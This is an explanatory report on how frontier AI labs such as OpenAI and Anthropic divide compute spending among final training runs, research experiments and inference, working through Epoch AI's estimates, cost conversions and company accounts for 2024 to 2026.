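# How frontier AI labs divide compute among final training runs, research experiments and inference

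## What labs use compute for and how it is counted

Frontier AI labs are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They depend on compute, the calculations that large fleets of specialised chips perform in data centres. According to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, compute was Anthropic's largest operating expense in the second quarter of 2026, at $5.6 billion against revenue of $11.6 billion.

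Labs use compute to train the models they release, to do the research behind those models, and to run finished models for customers and their own staff, which is called inference. Popular accounts often divide compute into only training and inference. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) object that the run that produces a named model is only the last step of a long and costly exploration. They add that discussions of a frontier model's cost, or of legal thresholds based on compute, often count only that last step. Two people who agree on the facts can therefore give different figures for the compute a model took if only one of them counts the exploration.

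### From first idea to daily use

A researcher can first test a change to how a language model learns on a small model, using a few chips for a few days. A good result is only weak evidence that the change will help a large model, since many changes that help small models stop helping at larger sizes. The lab therefore repeats the test on progressively larger models to see whether the gain persists. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* cites testing whether an algorithm scales well as an example of why experiments need so much compute. Runs that prepare for the final training run are often called "derisking runs". They let a lab find bad settings and instabilities before it commits a large cluster for months.

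Labs also use compute to generate synthetic data. Existing models write practice problems, worked solutions or cleaner versions of messy text, and the new model learns from them. The computation is inference, because a finished model is producing output, but it belongs with experiments under research compute because its purpose is to build another model.

The final training run comes next. It starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection while thousands of chips work in step. Post-training follows, and it combines fine-tuning on chosen examples with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, called rollouts, a program or another model scores them, and an update makes the better attempts more likely. Denain and Wu include both pre-training and post-training in the final run, and the term has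 that meaning in the rest of this report. The final run and research compute together make up development compute, which Epoch AI calls R&D compute.

Evaluation happens both during training runs and separately from them. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) draws on the logs of 3,534 training runs behind Moshi, a speech model from the open-science lab Kyutai. Core training took 90% of the chip time. Validation, a periodic check on held-back data, took 2.8%, and fuller evaluation took 7.2%, about a quarter of it spent generating samples for people to judge. Kyutai is a small lab and Moshi was an unusual project, so a frontier lab's percentages may be quite different. Evaluation within a training run is counted in the same category as that run. Separate tests, such as safety checks on a finished model, count as research compute. So do ablations,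 experiments that remove one component of a model to learn what it contributed, even when the lab does them after the final run has ended.

Once the lab releases the model, the compute used to answer requests from users and paying clients is customer inference. Unlike training, it has no natural end point, and it grows with use. The lab's own staff also use the model to write code, read logs or run the next batch of small experiments. This is internal inference, and the part that serves research also counts as research compute. Internal inference for the legal department or the sales team does not count as development compute.

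### Cases on the boundary

A training run that engineers stop in its third month because the results disappoint counts as research compute, even if it is as large as any the lab has attempted and technically looks just like a final training run, because it yields no released model. Denain and Wu likewise count models that companies never release as exploration. The category therefore depends on a decision the lab makes after the compute has been used. If two labs do identical work but only one releases its model, the lab that shelves its model will have the higher research share. If engineers restart a stopped run from a copy saved in the second month and the restarted run leads to a release, the natural reading is that the first two months belong to the final run and the discarded third month to research.

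Reused base models raise a different problem because their compute can be counted more than once. A lab may pre-train one large base model and then build several products on it, each with its own post-training. If the base took 10^25 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers) and each of three releases added 10^24, then making any one release took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Adding up that figure for all three gives 3.3 × 10^25, which counts the base three times; the true total is 1.3 × 10^25. Denain and Wu avoid this double-counting. Epoch AI took a similar approach in its breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending, assigning the company's "o-series" reasoning models only 1% to 30% of the compute of the base models on which it presumed OpenAI had built them. That range is wide because outsiders know little about post-training.

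Rollouts are technically inference, but they are classified differently when compute is sorted by purpose. Rollouts in the final run count as part of that run, because the released model learned from them directly, while rollouts in an experimental run count as research compute. Synthetic data that an older model generated before the final run is harder to classify. The new model learned from that data too, yet Denain and Wu list synthetic data generation among the costs that come before the final run. The distinction is defensible, since a lab can reuse a dataset in many models while rollouts come from the model in training, but it is a convention. A lab that moved work from one category to the other would change its reported split without changing much else.

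The last case is an employee who asks the public chatbot to fix an experiment's code. The request may run on the same chips as a customer's and look identical. By purpose, it is internal inference and, because it supports an experiment, also research compute. In practice, the lab could easily count it in the total for serving the product. For OpenAI in 2024, Epoch AI had reported figures for training, research and inference but no separate one for staff use, so outsiders can't tell which of the three includes it.

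Most outside estimates also calculate research compute by subtracting the estimated compute for final runs from total development compute. This matters for all four cases because any final run that the analyst misses is counted as research. For instance, Denain and Wu leave out models that a company trained and served directly to customers without a public release, though they doubt that this affects their results much.

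### From FLOP to money

There are three common ways to measure compute. FLOP count the arithmetic. Chip-hours count how long the lab occupies the chips. Money counts what the lab pays for them. The conversion that Denain and Wu use links all three:

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could do each second under perfect conditions. Real jobs run slower than this because chips have to wait for data from memory and from other chips. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a job achieves. Multiplying peak speed by utilisation, and then by the 3,600 seconds in an hour, gives the useful work one chip does in an hour.

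The low end of Epoch AI's range for OpenAI's GPT-4o is a training run of 10^25 FLOP. An Nvidia H100, the chip that analysts use as a yardstick, has a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. At 35% utilisation, it delivers about 3.46 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or 1.25 × 10^18 per hour, so the run needs about 8 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs $16 million. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would finish the run in roughly 33 days.

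The result depends heavily on the assumptions. For pre-training, Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15% to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. They set utilisation lower than Epoch AI usually does because the Chinese companies in their study used H800s, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower memory and connections. At 15% utilisation, the same 10^25 FLOP takes about 19 million chip-hours. The training would cost $12 million at the highest utilisation and lowest price, and $56 million at the lowest utilisation and highest price.

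Reinforcement learning makes this worse because its rollouts are inference, which tends to use chips less fully than training does. Denain and Wu's main text gives utilization as 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, but their appendix gives 1% to 10%, and they do not explain the discrepancy. At 5%, a reinforcement learning stage of 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the pre-training example, would take 5.6 million chip-hours and cost about $11 million, or about 70% as much as the pre-training.

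Some developers train partly with 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster. For such runs, Denain and Wu raise the peak to 1.513 × 10^15 operations per second, which cuts the chip-hours by about a third if utilisation is unchanged.

An analyst who knows roughly how many chips a lab used and for how long can estimate the cost without a FLOP count, by multiplying the number of chips by the hours and the price per chip-hour. Epoch AI estimated the cost of GPT-4.5 this way because it had better evidence about the cluster and the length of the run than about the FLOP count. When there is enough evidence to use both methods, analysts can check one estimate against the other.

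### Comparing different chips

Chip-hours are a clear measure of compute only when all the chips are the same. Forlini reports that Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and graphics processors from Nvidia and AMD. These chips do different amounts of computation in an hour, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI (2026) divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies the ratio by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. For chips that don't support 8-bit operations, the calculation uses 16-bit speeds.

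H100-equivalents measure a fleet's capacity, which must be multiplied by hours and utilisation to give the amount of work done. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. If a single job could occupy all of it, that fleet would supply the 8 million chip-hours of the worked example in under five hours. These estimates cover the compute a lab uses, whoever owns it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs, while Google DeepMind has access to only part of what its parent company owns.

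Peak speed is also a poor guide to capacity for some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in November 2026 that capacity for agentic inference, the kind AI agents need, grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Growth in a fleet's H100-equivalents can therefore understate growth in its capacity for inference.

A count of chips also doesn't show what they are doing at a given moment. According to an unnamed source in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs. If the same chips serve customers by day and train models at night, dividing their compute between the two uses requires a record of the hours spent on each.

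### Why the three measures give different shares

Money and chip-hours give the same split if every chip-hour costs the same. FLOP give a different split because some work does more arithmetic per chip-hour. Denain and Wu argue that research workloads tend to have lower utilisation than final runs because experiments lose time to waiting between runs, failed jobs, debugging and idle chips, whereas engineers tune a final run to keep the hardware busy. They do not quantify the gap, but its possible effect can be illustrated with a hypothetical lab that spends $100 million on development compute at $2 per chip-hour, with the final run at 35% utilisation and research at 15%.

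| Measure | Final run | Research | Final run's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $20 million | $80 million | 20% |
| Chip-hours | 10 million | 40 million | 20% |
| FLOP | 1.2 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 37% |

The same final run accounts for a fifth of the spending but more than a third of the arithmetic operations (FLOP). Applying spending shares from a company's accounts to FLOP would therefore overstate the share used for research.

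Chip prices can also make a run's share of spending differ from its share of chip-hours. If this lab paid $3 an hour for the newest chips in its final run and $1.50 an hour for older ones in research, the final run would still account for a fifth of the chip-hours but a third of the spending.

How far the FLOP share rises depends on how much of the final run is reinforcement learning, which has low utilisation wherever it happens. If half of the final run's chip-hours in the table went to reinforcement learning at 5% utilisation, the run's average utilisation would drop from 35% to 20%, and its share of FLOP from 37% to 25%, not far above its share of spending. So experiments probably take a smaller share of FLOP than of money when the final run is mostly pre-training, but this is less certain when the run includes a great deal of reinforcement learning.

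### A share of what?

Any percentage also needs a stated denominator, because a writer can make final training look smaller by choosing a larger total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on development compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. The final runs of its released models cost around $500 million, which is about 10% of development compute but about 7% of the $6.8 billion total.

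As a lab gains customers, the gap widens between final runs' share of development compute and their share of all compute. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly evenly between development and inference. If final runs had stayed at 10% of development compute, they would have fallen to about 5% of the total, even if OpenAI had not changed how it does research. The share of development compute is therefore the better guide to how labs build models, while the share of all compute better reflects how they use their data centres.

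In some arguments about AI policy, the denominator is even larger and includes all the AI chips in the world. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, for all purposes combined. Its final training runs used a small fraction of that.

"All of OpenAI's compute" may or may not include the inference behind Microsoft's products. Microsoft licenses OpenAI's models for products such as Copilot and pays for that inference itself. Epoch AI presumes that the $1.8 billion leaves it out, and thinks the missing amount is significant but possibly smaller than OpenAI's own inference bill. Including it would lower the final runs' share of the total below 7%, but their share of development compute would not change.

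## The OpenAI estimate for 2024

Companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute, so Epoch AI combined two kinds of evidence to estimate that final training runs accounted for about 10% of OpenAI's spending on development compute in 2024. It took the total, about $5 billion, from financial projections that OpenAI prepared for investors. It based the amount for final training runs, about $500 million, on outside estimates of the compute used to train each released model.

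### Where the $5 billion comes from

While OpenAI was raising money in autumn 2024, journalists saw documents it had sent to potential investors. *OpenAI sees $5 billion loss in 2024 and soaring sales* (Ma, 2024) summarised what the New York Times had found in them, and *OpenAI Projections Imply Losses Tripling to $14 Billion in 2026* (Weinberg, 2024) later gave more detail in The Information. Epoch AI took three figures for 2024 from these two articles: $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over multiple years.

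A company that amortises a cost spreads it over several years' accounts, so a $1 billion charge in one year can be part of a larger cost. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule, with half of the cost appearing in the 2024 accounts. On that assumption, the full cost was $2 billion, which brings development compute to $5 billion.

This is the weakest step in the estimate. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) acknowledges that the meaning of the research line is "not entirely clear" and justifies the assumption by noting that companies typically amortise chips over several years. But companies amortise chips they have bought, and Epoch AI also says that OpenAI rented practically all of its compute in 2024, so it probably had little to amortise.

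Doubling the charge also assumes that none of it came from spending in 2023. If OpenAI had spent $500 million on research compute in 2023 under the same schedule, $250 million of the 2024 charge would come from that spending, and the outlay in 2024 would be $1.5 billion. The outlay could therefore have been at most $2 billion under a two-year schedule. A longer schedule would allow a larger outlay. Over four years, for example, a $1 billion charge could represent $4 billion in spending, for a total of $7 billion.

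The $3 billion for training might have a similar problem. Siegler notes in *OpenAI Must Scale a Massive Money Mountain* that OpenAI's projected profit for 2026 seems to rely on spreading training costs over several years. If the $3 billion also includes only part of what OpenAI spent on training that year, the actual spending would be higher and the final runs' share lower.

The figures are consistent with one another. TheWrap's *Four Truths About OpenAI's Wild Financial Position* gives projected revenue of $4 billion and a loss of $5 billion, which implies costs of $9 billion. It lists $3 billion for training, $2 billion for inference, $700 million each for salaries and payments to Microsoft, and $500 million for data. That leaves $2.1 billion, enough to cover the $1 billion research charge. The separate figure for data also helps, because earlier press estimates had combined data licensing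 with training compute. But these numbers all come from one set of projections, so their agreement is only weak evidence that OpenAI's forecasts were right. Audited accounts provide better support. Zitron later reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that they put total research and development expenses in 2024 at $7.81 billion, enough to include $5 billion of compute.

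### What GPT-4.5 cost

GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the numerator. OpenAI released it on 27 February 2025 and described it in the accompanying system card as its largest model yet (OpenAI, 2025). According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had called the model Orion internally.

Epoch AI gives a low and a high value for each of three inputs, meant as the 10th and 90th percentiles. The run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. A reasonable midpoint for ranges like these is the geometric mean, the square root of the low value times the high one, which treats a guess of double the true value as no likelier than a guess of half of it. The midpoints are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 an hour:

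63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

The run therefore took about 185 million chip-hours. It would have cost $130 million with all three inputs at their low values and $1.19 billion with all three at their high values. Both extremes are unlikely, since three separate guesses would all have to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the 10th to 90th percentile range for the cost is about $205 million to $750 million.

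The number of chips is the most uncertain input. Epoch AI based it on Microsoft's data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, using a third-party estimate and its own analysis of satellite images. But Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the compute for the model "was not available as part of one cluster" and that OpenAI had to train across several. Epoch AI's range could still be right if those clusters were all on one site, but it may be too low if the run also used chips elsewhere.

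The size of OpenAI's whole fleet limits how far the midpoint estimate of 63,000 chips could be too low. In later work on who uses AI chips, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 386,000 at the end of 2024. With steady percentage growth, it would have had about 200,000 in mid-2024, when GPT-4.5 was in training. The midpoint estimate is almost a third of that.

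Press reports offer another check. Seetharaman (2024), in *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*, put a large Orion run at about half a billion dollars. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future*, which summarises the same Wall Street Journal article, gives that figure for six months of training. At that rate, 122 days would cost about $330 million, reasonably close to $390 million. Epoch AI's own figures for GPT-4.5 are not entirely consistent. The main text of its article on GPT-5 uses "around $200 million" for GPT-4.5's pre-training, while a footnote puts the model's expected cost slightly below the roughly $500 million for xAI's Grok 4.

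The price per chip-hour could be too high. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic lose billions on AI development and operations* reports that Microsoft charged OpenAI a discounted $1.30 an hour for the A100, the H100's predecessor. If OpenAI got a similar discount on H100s and paid $1.50, the same run would have cost about $280 million.

### The other released models

For everything else, Epoch AI started from FLOP estimates. The table gives these in dollars, assuming 35% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, as in the earlier worked example. It again uses geometric means, and it counts the five reasoning models and three GPT-4o updates that Epoch AI names.

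| Models | Epoch AI's range | Midpoint cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP | $36 million |
| GPT-4o mini | 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP | $5 million |
| Sora Turbo (video) | 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP | $16 million |
| o-series reasoning models | 1% to 30% of the base model, each | $6 million |
| Updates of GPT-4o | 1% to 100% of GPT-4o, each | $11 million |

The midpoint estimates for the models other than GPT-4.5 add up to about $75 million. Epoch AI's figure must be a little higher, because Denain and Wu give OpenAI's share as 9.6%, or $480 million, which leaves $90 million after GPT-4.5. Some difference is expected because a few very wide ranges raise the likely total above the sum of the midpoints. Sora Turbo's range spans a factor of 100, and at the top of that range the model would cost $160 million. Even so, GPT-4.5 accounts for about four fifths of the $480 million, so an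 error in its cost matters far more than an error in any other model's.

### How wrong the estimate would have to be

The next table shows the final runs' share of development compute under different assumptions. The columns vary the total: $3 billion excludes the research line, $4 billion takes the $1 billion charge at face value, and $7 billion assumes a four-year schedule. The rows vary the cost of the final runs, up to $1.77 billion if every model were at the top of its range.

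| Cost of final runs | $3 billion | $4 billion | $5 billion (Epoch AI) | $7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 17% | 13% | 10% | 7% |
| $1 billion | 33% | 25% | 20% | 14% |
| $1.77 billion | 59% | 44% | 35% | 25% |
| Cost needed for half | $1.5 billion | $2 billion | $2.5 billion | $3.5 billion |

Dropping the amortisation assumption raises the final runs' share from 10% to 13%, and also doubling their cost raises it to 25%. Final runs become the majority in only one scenario, where every released model is at its 90th percentile and OpenAI's research compute is zero. With Epoch AI's total, final runs would have to cost five times the estimate to become the majority. GPT-4.5 alone would have fallen slightly short of that amount even if it had used all of the roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents OpenAI had in mid-2024 for 165 days. At $3 an hour each, that would have cost $2.4 billion.

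The 10% figure is rough, and the evidence is compatible with anything from about 5% to 25%. It is much more certain that final training runs used less than half of development compute.

Chip counts can check this estimate without relying on the investor documents. If OpenAI's fleet grew at a constant percentage rate from 103,000 to 386,000 H100-equivalents during 2024, it averaged about 214,000 and supplied about 1.9 billion chip-hours for all uses, including inference. GPT-4.5's 185 million chip-hours are 10% of that total, and adding the other released models brings the share to about 12%. If development used three quarters of the fleet, as the reported spending suggests, final runs took about 16% of development chip-hours, or about 24% if development used half.

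This test gives a higher share than the spending figures do, partly because the estimated fleet looks too small for the reported spending. At $1.50 to $3 an hour, 1.9 billion chip-hours would cost $2.8 billion to $5.6 billion, but reported spending totals $6.8 billion. Older chips could explain some of the gap. An A100 has about a third of the H100's peak speed, so even at the discounted $1.30 an hour it costs about $4 per H100-equivalent hour. OpenAI may also have spent less than it projected, or Epoch AI's fleet estimate may be too low.

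### Projections and release dates

OpenAI prepared the documents in September 2024, so the last quarter of the year was a forecast. According to The Deep View, which summarised reporting by The Information, OpenAI had already raised its estimate of 2024 training spending, including data licences, from $800 million to as much as $3 billion after speeding up its plans. But most of the year's spending had happened by September. If OpenAI expected 35% of its $5 billion to fall in the fourth quarter, and that forecast was wrong by 30% in either direction, the total would be between about $4.5 billion and $5.5 billion, and the final runs' share would be between 9% and 11%.

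A lab pays for a training run months before it releases the model. GPT-4.5, for example, probably trained from May to September 2024, by Epoch AI's dates, but OpenAI did not release it until February 2025. Epoch AI therefore compared OpenAI's spending in calendar 2024 with models that the company released or announced from the end of March 2024 to the end of March 2025.

The estimate can miscount models whose training or release falls partly outside 2024. OpenAI may have done some of GPT-4o's training in 2023, so the numerator may include compute it did not pay for in 2024. Removing GPT-4o would lower the share only to about 9%. A model that OpenAI trained in late 2024 and released in the summer of 2025 could cause a larger error, because Epoch AI's subtraction counts its final run as research.

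This error is also limited. The missing final runs would have to total $2 billion, the equivalent of five GPT-4.5s, to reach half of development compute. Nothing known about OpenAI's releases in those months suggests a total that large, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

### What counts as an experiment

Subtracting $500 million from $5 billion leaves $4.5 billion, which may not all be research. Denain and Wu describe it as scaling experiments, synthetic data generation, basic research "or other R&D workloads". Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) is less precise. Under the heading "Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments", it says that most of the fleet was running experiments that enable further development, rather than inference or training runs.

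The $4.5 billion is the spending that Epoch AI could not match to a released model, not a measurement of experiments. It includes both tests of speculative new architectures and routine tuning of products that OpenAI was about to ship. It therefore does not show how much OpenAI invests in fundamental research, the risky kind that may take years to produce results.

OpenAI's investor documents listed $3 billion for training and, before Epoch AI's adjustment, only $1 billion for research. If the $500 million for final runs came out of the training line, then $2.5 billion of the $4.5 billion residual was also compute that OpenAI called training. The Decoder's *OpenAI investors face high risks, internal forecasts show* reports that OpenAI also made separate projections for 2026, with $10 billion for training and $5 billion for research. Epoch AI merged the two lines because it did not know how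 OpenAI told them apart. That was sensible for estimating the total, but the "experiments" in the popular version of the finding may consist largely of compute that OpenAI classed as training.

Some of that $2.5 billion probably went to very large runs. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI held at least two long training sessions for Orion, and that each fell short of what its researchers had hoped. If one of them cost $500 million and contributed nothing to the released GPT-4.5, it is part of the $2.5 billion and cost as much as all the released models' final runs combined. Counting it as a final run would double spending on final runs and raise their share to 20%. Smaller derisking runs and models released after March 2025 would account for more of the $2.5 billion. The figure may also include idle time, since a company that reserves a cluster generally pays for it whether or not the chips are busy.

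The estimate still shows that the cost of OpenAI's released models in 2024 was a poor guide to its total spending on development, which was around ten times as large. The two can even move in opposite directions. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on development compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, although its flagship model of 2025 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5.

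### The dispute over inference

The claim that most of OpenAI's compute went to experiments also depends on the inference figure. With inference at the reported $1.8 billion, the $4.5 billion residual is 66% of all compute spending, but other reports give a much higher figure for inference.

In July 2024, Willison (2024) quoted an article in The Information whose source knew about the servers OpenAI rented from Microsoft. The source said the cluster was equivalent to 350,000 A100s, and that about 290,000 of these (more than 80%) were running ChatGPT. The Information estimated OpenAI's inference costs at $4 billion a year. That looks like the cost of the whole cluster, since 350,000 A100s at $1.30 an hour each cost almost exactly $4 billion a year. The 290,000 running ChatGPT would cost $3.3 billion.

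If the cluster had been all of OpenAI's compute, development would have had less than a fifth of the fleet, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-4.5 using almost a third of it that summer. More likely, the source described the older part of the fleet. By peak speed, 350,000 A100s equal about 110,000 H100s, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate for all of OpenAI at the end of 2023, and the fleet more than tripled over the following year. Even so, $3.3 billion for ChatGPT alone is well above the $1.8 billion in the investor documents.

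A later leak supports the same conclusion. Zitron, in *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference and Its Revenue Share*, published quarterly figures from documents on OpenAI's inference spending with Microsoft. They rise from $547 million in the first quarter of 2024 to $1.47 billion in the fourth, totaling $3.77 billion. The first three quarters alone come to $2.3 billion, so an over-cautious forecast for the fourth can't explain the gap from Epoch AI's $1.8 billion. Microsoft and OpenAI declined to comment, and The Decoder noted at the time that nobody had officially confirmed any of the figures. If the figures are right, they also undo one of Epoch AI's arguments for its total, which was that $1.8 billion of inference against $3.7 billion of revenue implied a plausible margin of about 50%. Inference spending of $3.77 billion would leave no margin.

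OpenAI may have counted only part of its inference in the figure it gave investors, which could explain the gap. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) revised their estimates of OpenAI's finances after hearing from people familiar with the matter. They raised their estimate of inference costs and moved the cost of serving free users out of sales and marketing. If the investor documents also put that cost under a heading other than inference, $1.8 billion and $3.77 billion could both be correct.

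The effect of the higher inference figure on the split depends on whether it adds to total spending or displaces development spending. If OpenAI spent $3.77 billion on inference on top of $5 billion on development, the residual falls from 66% to 51% of all compute, and final runs remain at 10% of development compute. If the total was still $6.8 billion and the extra inference spending came out of development, then development compute was only about $3 billion. Final runs would be 16% of that, and the residual would be 37% of all compute. Final runs are a small minority of development compute in both cases, but the claim that experiments took most of OpenAI's compute holds only in the first case, and only narrowly.

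Counting Microsoft's own use of OpenAI's models weakens that claim further. Epoch AI suggested that this inference may have cost less than OpenAI's own, because OpenAI's products reportedly earn more than Microsoft's equivalents. But revenue may be a poor guide, since a company can add AI features to products it already sells without charging extra. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry newsletter, wrote that most of the more than $50 billion a year Microsoft planned to spend on AI data centres was for internal workloads, and that much of this had been inference to run OpenAI's models in Microsoft's products. If Microsoft's inference cost the same as the $1.8 billion reported for OpenAI's, the residual would fall to 52% of the combined total, even without the leaked figures.

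These numbers don't show how much inference OpenAI ran for its own purposes. The inference bar in Epoch AI's chart, which rounds $1.8 billion up to $2 billion, covers serving products. *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) defines inference spending in Epoch AI's dataset as the cost of running models "to serve users", and puts research, development and training in a second category. By those definitions, the cost of running a model in 2024 to generate training data or help a researcher debug an experiment is an unknown part of the $5 billion.

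Subtracting one inference figure from the other does not isolate inference for research either. The figure in Zitron's documents might include it, which would explain some of the $2 billion difference from the investor figure, but free users' requests could explain the whole difference.

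## What company accounts show for 2025 and 2026

Company accounts are better evidence than investor projections because they record actual spending. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2024 and 2025 have leaked, and Anthropic and SpaceX published theirs in 2026 as they prepared to go public. The expense categories in these accounts correspond only roughly to development and inference.

### OpenAI's audited accounts

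Zitron obtained OpenAI's accounts, and the Financial Times verified them independently. The last column of the table shows how much of each 2025 expense went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest cloud supplier.

| Expense ($ billion) | 2024 | 2025 | Paid to Microsoft, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 10.59 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 6.05 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 0.53 |
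| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 0.04 |
| Total | 12.48 | 34.0 | 17.2 |

Zitron's article does not give OpenAI's definitions of these lines, but companies generally include similar costs in each. Research and development includes pay for researchers and engineers, often partly in shares, as well as data, software and development compute. Cost of revenue is what a company spends to deliver its product, which for an AI lab means customer inference, payment processing, customer support and any share of sales it owes to partners. Sales and marketing covers sales staff and advertising, and some AI companies also include the cost of serving free users.

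OpenAI spent 2.6 times as much on research and development as on cost of revenue in 2025, but $8.6 billion of that research and development spending went to employees and suppliers other than Microsoft, so the totals are a poor guide to how OpenAI divided its compute. Microsoft's charges are more useful because it mainly sold OpenAI cloud services. Zitron believes the $10.59 billion Microsoft charged for research was most likely for training, and TechSpot interprets the growth in cost of revenue as a probable sign of rising inference costs. If both interpretations are right, development accounted for 64% of Microsoft's combined charges for research and cost of revenue, and inference for 36%.

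### Why Epoch AI's split is more even

Epoch AI bases its roughly even split for OpenAI in 2025 on "reported figures". Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists $16.3 billion of cloud spending, including about $8 billion for development. OpenAI charged $10.6 billion of its spending at Microsoft alone to research and development, $2.6 billion more than Epoch AI's development figure. If the whole Microsoft charge was for development compute, an even split would require at least $21.2 billion of compute in total, almost $5 billion more than Epoch AI's total.

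Other cloud suppliers can't explain much of the difference. OpenAI rented from companies such as Oracle and CoreWeave and may have used them mostly for inference, but only $1.45 billion of its cost of revenue went to anyone other than Microsoft. Even if all of that paid for inference, and OpenAI did no research on other suppliers' chips, development would still be 59% of the total.

Inference for free users could also lower development's share, since OpenAI may have booked it to sales and marketing. Microsoft received only $527 million of OpenAI's sales and marketing spending, and counting all of that as inference lowers development's share to 57%. For an even split between development and inference, OpenAI would have had to spend another $2.6 billion of its marketing budget on inference from other suppliers. That is hard to believe, because Microsoft supplied most of the compute and received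 so little from that budget.

The disagreement would be larger if some of the payments to Microsoft were unrelated to compute. OpenAI's projections for 2024 included about $2 billion for inference and $700 million for payments to Microsoft. Their sum almost exactly matches the $2.65 billion cost of revenue in the audited accounts, so cost of revenue probably included both. The $700 million was 17.5% of projected revenue, and 17.5% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion would be $2.3 billion. Subtracting that from Microsoft's part of cost of revenue would leave $3.8 billion for inference and raise development's share to 74%. It would also explain how Microsoft's bill could exceed Epoch AI's figure for all cloud spending. Without the $2.3 billion, the bill would be $14.9 billion, which would leave $1.4 billion of Epoch AI's figure for other suppliers.

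The most likely explanation for the difference from Epoch AI's split is that OpenAI counted some inference as research and development. Zitron's earlier leak put OpenAI's inference spending with Microsoft at $3.77 billion in 2024, which is $1.12 billion more than its entire cost of revenue that year. Sales and marketing came to $1.11 billion, including salespeople's pay, so it could not have covered all of the excess. If both leaks are accurate, and the earlier one used "inference" in its ordinary sense, some of that inference must have been counted as research and development. OpenAI may have done the same in 2025. Some of the inference counted this way may have been internal.

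Epoch AI thinks inference for Microsoft's own products, which OpenAI did not pay for before 2026, could have used up to about 25% as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet. Adding that much inference to the Microsoft charges would lower development's share from 64% to 51%. But Epoch AI's $16.3 billion figure is OpenAI's own bill, so this added inference can't explain Epoch AI's even split.

Between half and three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 probably went to development. The published evidence does not support a narrower range without OpenAI's own definitions.

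### Anthropic's split for 2025

Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 was $4.1 billion for development and $2.7 billion for inference, or 60% and 40%. It based the estimate on projections that The Information reported in December 2025. The $4.1 billion was projected spending on training models, which Epoch AI took to cover all development compute. Epoch AI calculated the inference figure from revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin (the percentage of revenue left after the cost of delivering the product) of 40%. These imply a delivery cost of $2.7 billion, all of which Epoch AI treated as inference. The inference figure is too high if that cost includes customer support or payment fees, and too low if Anthropic counted free users' requests elsewhere.

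The two amounts add up to $6.8 billion, which matches the figure The Information reported for Anthropic's cloud spending that year. Anthropic's later filing suggests the total was slightly higher. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, the company spent $4.38 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2025 and earned $2.04 billion of revenue in the fourth quarter. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that Anthropic earned just under 70 cents of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute in the fourth quarter, which implies about $3 billion of spending. The year's total was therefore around $7.3 billion. Development's share would be 63% if the extra $500 million was all development and 56% if it was all inference.

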